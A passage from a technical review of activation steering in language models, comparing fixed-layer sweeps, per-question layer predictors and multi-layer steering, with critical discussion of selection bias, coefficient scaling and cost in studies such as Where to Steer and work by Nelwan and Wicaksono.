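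The layers with the highest scores differed between models, so the scores do not support a universal rule of choosing a middle layer. Scores were highest in layers 5 to 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, but mostly towards the earlier layers of Llama 3.3 70B and the later layers of Qwen 2.5 14B and 32B. For some types of concept, Llama 3.3 70B had one peak between layers 10 and 40 and another between layers 65 and 75.

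Attention shows that a token reads the instruction, but not how much this changes its activation. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured this change by running the same answer through the model with and without the instruction in the prompt and comparing the activations at each layer. To isolate one layer's contribution, they gave that layer the activations from the run with the instruction, but replaced those at the instruction's tokens with activations from the run without it. The resulting change in the layer's output showed how much the layer had added by reading the instruction.

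They did this for three models and three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). In eight of the nine combinations, the layer already used for single-layer steering was either the last layer with a large contribution or the one right after it. The instruction's accumulated effect began to level off around the same depth. This fits the idea that the persona is mostly determined by then and that the later layers turn it into words.

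| Model | Layers in model | Steered layer, counted from 1 | Relative depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 28 | 16 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32 | 16 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, evil and sycophancy | 28 | 20 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, hallucination | 28 | 16 | 0.57 |

The match is weaker evidence than eight out of nine suggests. Only six of the nine combinations compare the signal with an earlier search, because *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) found the layers for two of the models by testing, but Heyman and Vandeputte set the layer for Llama 3.2 3B themselves. The nine combinations are also far from independent, since seven use layer 16 and the curves for the three traits look very similar within each model. Accepting either of two adjacent layers makes a match easier, especially without a fixed threshold for a "large" contribution. A stricter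 test would set that threshold in advance, predict the layer for a new model and then run a sweep.

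## When one fixed layer is not enough

A layer sweep picks the layer with the best average over all questions, and Tan and colleagues found that this layer is much the same from one dataset to the next. Individual questions can still respond best at different layers, as in this invented example with two questions:

| Steerability | Layer 11 | Layer 13 | Layer 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question 1 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
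| Question 2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Mean | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Layer 13 has the highest mean in the sweep, although it isn't the best layer for either question. Choosing the best layer for each question would raise the mean from 1.5 to 2.2.

### How far the best layer moves between questions

In *Where to Steer* (April 2026), Gadgil and colleagues measured this variation on 13 behaviours with 1,000 multiple-choice questions each. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat (32 layers) and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat (40 layers) with mean-difference vectors and computed each question's steerability at every layer. Picking the best layer for each question with hindsight raised steerability by an average of 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen, compared with the best fixed layer. On average, the best layer for a question was 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 layers away in Qwen.

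They also built a tiny model to prove that such differences can arise. Between its two steerable layers, a step sets all negative numbers to zero. For one input, the second coordinate is −32 before this step, so it still becomes zero after a push at layer 1. That push therefore changes only the first coordinate, which helps the behaviour. A push at layer 2 also raises the second coordinate, which does harm. For another input, the second coordinate is positive, so the step leaves it unchanged, and layer 2 is the better choice. The proof shows that the best layer can depend on the input, but not how often this happens in real models.

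### Why the hindsight gain is inflated

The selection bias that inflates the best score in a sweep is stronger here, because each layer is chosen using a single question. A layer may score best by luck because details such as the wording or the order of the options favour it, and a reworded version of the question may favour another layer. This luck is not measurement noise, since repeating the run would give almost the same log-probabilities.

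Suppose ten layers all have a true steerability of 1.26 on every question, and these details add independent random variation with a standard deviation of 0.45. The highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 1.95. That is a gain of 55%, even though the layers are equally good. Real layers are neither equally good nor independent, so this doesn't show that the whole gain is luck, only that luck could produce a gain of that size.

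Computer scientists face the same difficulty when they try to pick the best algorithm for each problem. *Towards Meta-Algorithm Selection* (2020) defines the perfect choice by each algorithm's expected performance, so that a single lucky run doesn't decide it. For steering, one could average each layer's score over several rewordings and option orders, pick the layer with the best average, and then score it on new rewordings. Gadgil and colleagues picked and scored the layer on the same version of each question, so 55% and 86% are upper limits for any method of choosing one layer per question with these vectors.

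### Predicting the layer from the prompt

In use, nobody knows the best layer for a new question, so it has to be predicted from the prompt. The method in *Where to Steer* works as follows:

1. Split each behaviour's questions into 400 for training, 100 for validation and 500 for testing.
2. Steer every training question at every layer with seven coefficients, and label the question with the layer where its steerability is highest.
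3. Turn the question into a list of 3,072 numbers with an OpenAI text-embedding model.
4. Train a small neural network to predict the label from these numbers.
5. For a new question, steer at the layer to which the network gives the highest probability.

The network can choose only layers that were best for at least one training question, which leaves about 24 of 32 layers in Llama and 35 of 40 in Qwen.

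The next table compares the predicted layer with the fixed one on test questions. The first row uses the same prompt format as the training data. In the other rows, the system message or the user's message includes a sentence saying that the model has or lacks the trait.

| Sentence added to the prompt | Llama, fixed | Llama, predicted | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
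| None | 1.259 | 1.502 | 1.493 | 1.675 |
| System message, has the trait | 1.422 | 1.821 | 1.427 | 1.685 |
| System message, lacks the trait | 1.503 | 1.902 | 1.143 | 1.472 |
| User's message, has the trait | 1.140 | 1.674 | 1.295 | 1.454 |
| User's message, lacks the trait | 1.028 | 1.172 | 0.939 | 1.154 |

On ordinary prompts, the gain was 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen. The survey *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018) measures a selection method by how much it closes the gap between the best single choice and the perfect choice. By that measure, the predictor closed about 35% of the gap in Llama and 14% in Qwen. With the added sentences, the gain was between 12% and 47%. This is a fairly mild test of new conditions because the questions still come from the same 13 datasets.

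With the predictor, steering also backfired on fewer questions. The share of questions that moved in the intended direction rose from 75% to 85% in Llama, but only from 83% to 85% in Qwen.

Changing the training labels improved the predictions, which suggests that many of the original labels did reflect luck. Instead of always labeling a question with its best layer, Gadgil and colleagues chose, from its two or three best layers, the one that was most often best across the dataset. This raised the gain to 22% in Llama with three candidates, and to 17% in Qwen with two.

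Adapting the vector to each input helped more than adapting the layer. Learn to Steer, an earlier method, trains a small network to produce a separate vector for each one. At a fixed layer, it reached a steerability of 2.098 in Llama and 1.888 in Qwen, well above what ordinary vectors achieved at predicted layers. Using its vectors at predicted layers raised steerability to 2.363 and 2.071.

For longer answers, the researchers compared the log-probabilities of prepared good and bad responses. Predicting the layer raised steerability for safety from −0.045 to 0.857 in Llama and from 5.044 to 5.982 in Qwen. The truthfulness results are harder to trust because the paper lists the same two averages (0.715 and 0.830) for both models, probably a copying error. GPT-5.5 rated text steered at a coefficient of 1 about the same, on average, as unsteered text for fluency, repetition and coherence.

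The largest improvement was in Qwen3 32B, a newer model with 64 layers, where the predictor raised steerability from 0.229 to 0.985. But the fixed layer was a very weak baseline, since steering there moved only 52% of questions in the intended direction. One would expect a share this close to half if the vector mostly favoured one answer letter regardless of the question. The predictor could then do well just by detecting which letter is right and choosing a layer where the vector favours it. *Where to Steer* compares its predictor only with fixed layers, which does not rule this out.

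### Adding vectors at several layers

Another option is to steer at more than one layer, which makes the search much larger. A model with 32 layers has 4,960 possible sets of three layers and 35,960 sets of four. An 80-layer model has 82,160 sets of three.

The injections also accumulate in the residual stream. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering*, from August 2026, Nelwan and Wicaksono found that vectors from layers 13 to 19 point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.65 in Llama 3 8B and 0.61 in Aya Expanse 8B. If K vectors have the same length L and a cosine similarity of c with each other, and the layers in between leave them unchanged, their sum has length

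L × √(K + K(K − 1)c)

For three vectors with c = 0.65, this is 2.6 L, so three injections at α = 1 are close to one at α = 2.6.

Comparisons between steering at one layer and at several can be misleading, because steering at several layers adds more vectors for the same α. Gadgil and colleagues also steered at the two layers their predictor ranked highest, which raised the steerability of mean-difference vectors by a further 16% in Llama and 25% in Qwen. But steerability is the slope per unit of α, and doubling the length of a single vector would double that slope if the response were linear, so these gains are not evidence that two layers work better than one. With the input-specific vectors from Learn to Steer, adding a second layer roughly halved steerability on multiple-choice questions.

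Nelwan and Wicaksono tested limiting the total push by dividing each coefficient by √K, where K is the number of steered layers. The effect was clearest when they steered all 32 layers of Llama. At full strength, steering lowered the average probability of the intended answer by 12 to 32 points, depending on the trait, and often reduced the text to nonsense. With each coefficient divided by √32, steering raised the probability by 8 to 12 points.

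Dividing by √K keeps the total strength constant only if the vectors are perpendicular. With three vectors and c = 0.65, the total is still 1.5 times that of a single vector, so a comparison at equal strength needs a divisor of about 2.6 instead of 1.7. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) steers language-model agents at three adjacent layers (17 to 19 in Qwen3 4B and 8B) and limits the effect on the output instead of fixing the total strength. At each token, it uses the largest strength from a fixed list that keeps the KL divergence from the unsteered prediction below a threshold.

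### Which selectors work without the answers

Nelwan and Wicaksono tested all 4,960 sets of three layers on every test question, so practical selection methods can be compared with the true optimum. They used the same two models and six traits as in their comparison with LayerNavigator's separation score. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, in the probability of the answer that matches the trait, with α = 1 at each layer. It excludes questions where the unsteered model already gave that answer a probability of at least 0.99, since they have almost no room to improve. Of the 600 test questions, 350 remain for Llama and 120 for Aya.

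| How the three layers are chosen | Needs the test answers? | Llama | Aya |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best set for each question | Yes | +32.5 | +21.7 |
| Three strongest single layers for each question | Yes | +31.4 | +18.3 |
| Best fixed set on the test questions | Yes | +26.0 | +16.6 |
| Predicted ranking for each question | No | +30.3 | +15.3 |
| Two fixed sets, one for each predicted answer | No | +30.1 | +20.8 |
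| Best fixed set on the training questions | No | +25.4 | +15.9 |
| LayerNavigator's top three | No | +20.1 | +0.6 |

Scoring each layer separately and taking the three strongest comes close to the optimum, with 32 steered runs per question instead of the 4,960 needed to try every set of three. This works because the effect of steering two layers together was typically within a few tenths of a point of the sum of their separate effects. But both methods need the correct answer to each question, so they are useful only as reference points and as a source of training data.

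The predicted ranking, the researchers' own deployable method, passes an embedding of the prompt through a small network, as *Where to Steer* does. The network learns the relative effect of every layer instead of a single best layer, so a near-tie between two layers harms its training less. Averaged across the six traits, its share of the optimal gain was 93% on Llama and 66% on Aya.

Choosing between two fixed sets of layers usually worked at least as well as the predicted ranking. Nelwan and Wicaksono found the best set for questions where the trait's answer is "Yes" and the best set for those where it is "No", then used a simple classifier to predict the answer from the prompt and select the matching set. The predicted ranking beat this method in only 4 of 12 comparisons on Llama and in none of 12 on Aya. Most of the benefit therefore comes from knowing which answer to push towards, because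 steering at some layers pushes towards "Yes" and at others towards "No", even when the vector is meant to represent the trait.

Finding the fixed sets used in this comparison took 992,000 steered runs for each combination of trait, model and way of setting the coefficients, while the ranking's training data took 6,400. Fixed sets found with only 6,400 runs still won all 12 comparisons on Aya but lost 8 of 12 on Llama.

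To check whether questions have real layer preferences beyond this, the researchers steered each question with the best layers of another question that had the same answer. A question's own layers did better in every case, which they take as evidence that the choice is not just selection bias. But this result was almost guaranteed, because a question's own layers are by definition the best of all 4,960 sets for that exact prompt. Borrowed layers cannot beat them, even if the preference would vanish after a small change in wording.

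Borrowed layers still gave +29.0 on Llama (89% of the optimal gain) and +14.9 on Aya (68%). So at most 11% of the optimal gain on Llama and 32% on Aya depends on anything about the question other than its answer.

The classifier predicted the wrong answer in only 3.4% of test evaluations, so someone who just wants the right "Yes" or "No" could use its prediction and skip the steering. Steering is needed for longer text, but there the advantage of choosing layers for each question mostly disappeared. A judge model read the explanations that the steered models wrote for their answers. On Llama, 64% of explanations endorsed the trait with the predicted ranking and 65% with LayerNavigator's fixed layers. On Aya, the figures were 45% and 41%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

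Nelwan and Wicaksono also let the number of layers vary. Their method starts with the highest-ranked layer and adds one layer at a time until the probability of the predicted answer no longer rises noticeably or the model becomes much less likely to answer "Yes" or "No" at all. It used an average of 2.6 layers on Llama and 1.8 on Aya, and kept nearly all of the gain from steering three layers. It reduced damage to the text mainly for one trait on Llama, the desire to create allies. For that trait, perplexity rose by an average of 20 instead of 45, but the gain also fell from 15.9 to 10.6 points.

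### When the extra machinery is worth its cost

The most relevant comparison is with a single layer chosen by a sweep. This table uses all 600 test questions for each model, including those with little room to improve. The fixed layer is the one chosen in hindsight for the comparison with LayerNavigator, so it has a slight advantage.

| Steering method | Llama | Aya |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best fixed layer | +7.8 | +1.9 |
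| One predicted layer for each question | +9.4 | +1.8 |
| Best single layer for each question, with hindsight | +9.9 | +2.4 |
| Three predicted layers, coefficients divided by √3 | +12.3 | +2.3 |
| Three predicted layers at full strength | +16.6 | +3.2 |

Choosing one layer for each question added less than two points on Llama and nothing on Aya. Even choosing the best layer in hindsight would have added only about two points on Llama. Steering at three layers did much better on Llama, but it also applied a stronger push overall, and the researchers did not test the fixed layer at a larger coefficient. A single layer at α = 2 might match much of this gain.

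The overhead at run time is small. Nelwan and Wicaksono's complete method adds about 2% to the time for a 200-token answer on Llama and needs 2.2 GB of extra memory, while predicting the layer in *Where to Steer* adds 11% to 18% to the time per example. Preparation takes more compute. The predictor needs a label for each of 400 training questions, which takes 400 × 32 × 7 = 89,600 evaluations in Llama. Gadgil and colleagues treat preparation as equal for fixed and predicted layers because both use the same sweep, but 100 questions with both signs, or 6,400 evaluations, are enough to choose a reasonable fixed layer. The predictor also has to be retrained for each new behaviour or model.

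Per-question selection is worth considering when steering at the swept layer moves the answers to many questions in the wrong direction, several hundred labelled questions are available, and the prompts in use will resemble them. Before training a predictor of the best layer, one can use the sweep's scores to find each question's best layer, then reword the question, swap its answer options, and check whether that layer still beats the fixed one. If the advantage disappears, there is little for a predictor to learn.

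If the advantage remains, a sensible first step is to divide the questions into two or three recognisable groups, such as those whose intended answer is "Yes" and those whose intended answer is "No", and run a separate sweep for each. A predictor is worth training only if it clearly beats this simpler method on new questions.

Steering several layers makes most sense when a single layer cannot produce the behaviour at any strength that leaves the text intact, or when later layers cancel its effect. The swept layer and its two neighbours are a reasonable first set. A comparison with the single layer should use a separately tuned coefficient for each and allow both the same KL divergence on ordinary prompts. Fixed sets need more care as they grow. In tests by Nelwan and Wicaksono, steering the single layer with the highest average effect corrected 140 answers and spoiled 12, out of 2,400 evaluations.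 Steering the top three layers corrected 223 and spoiled 96, and the top five corrected 228 and spoiled 249.
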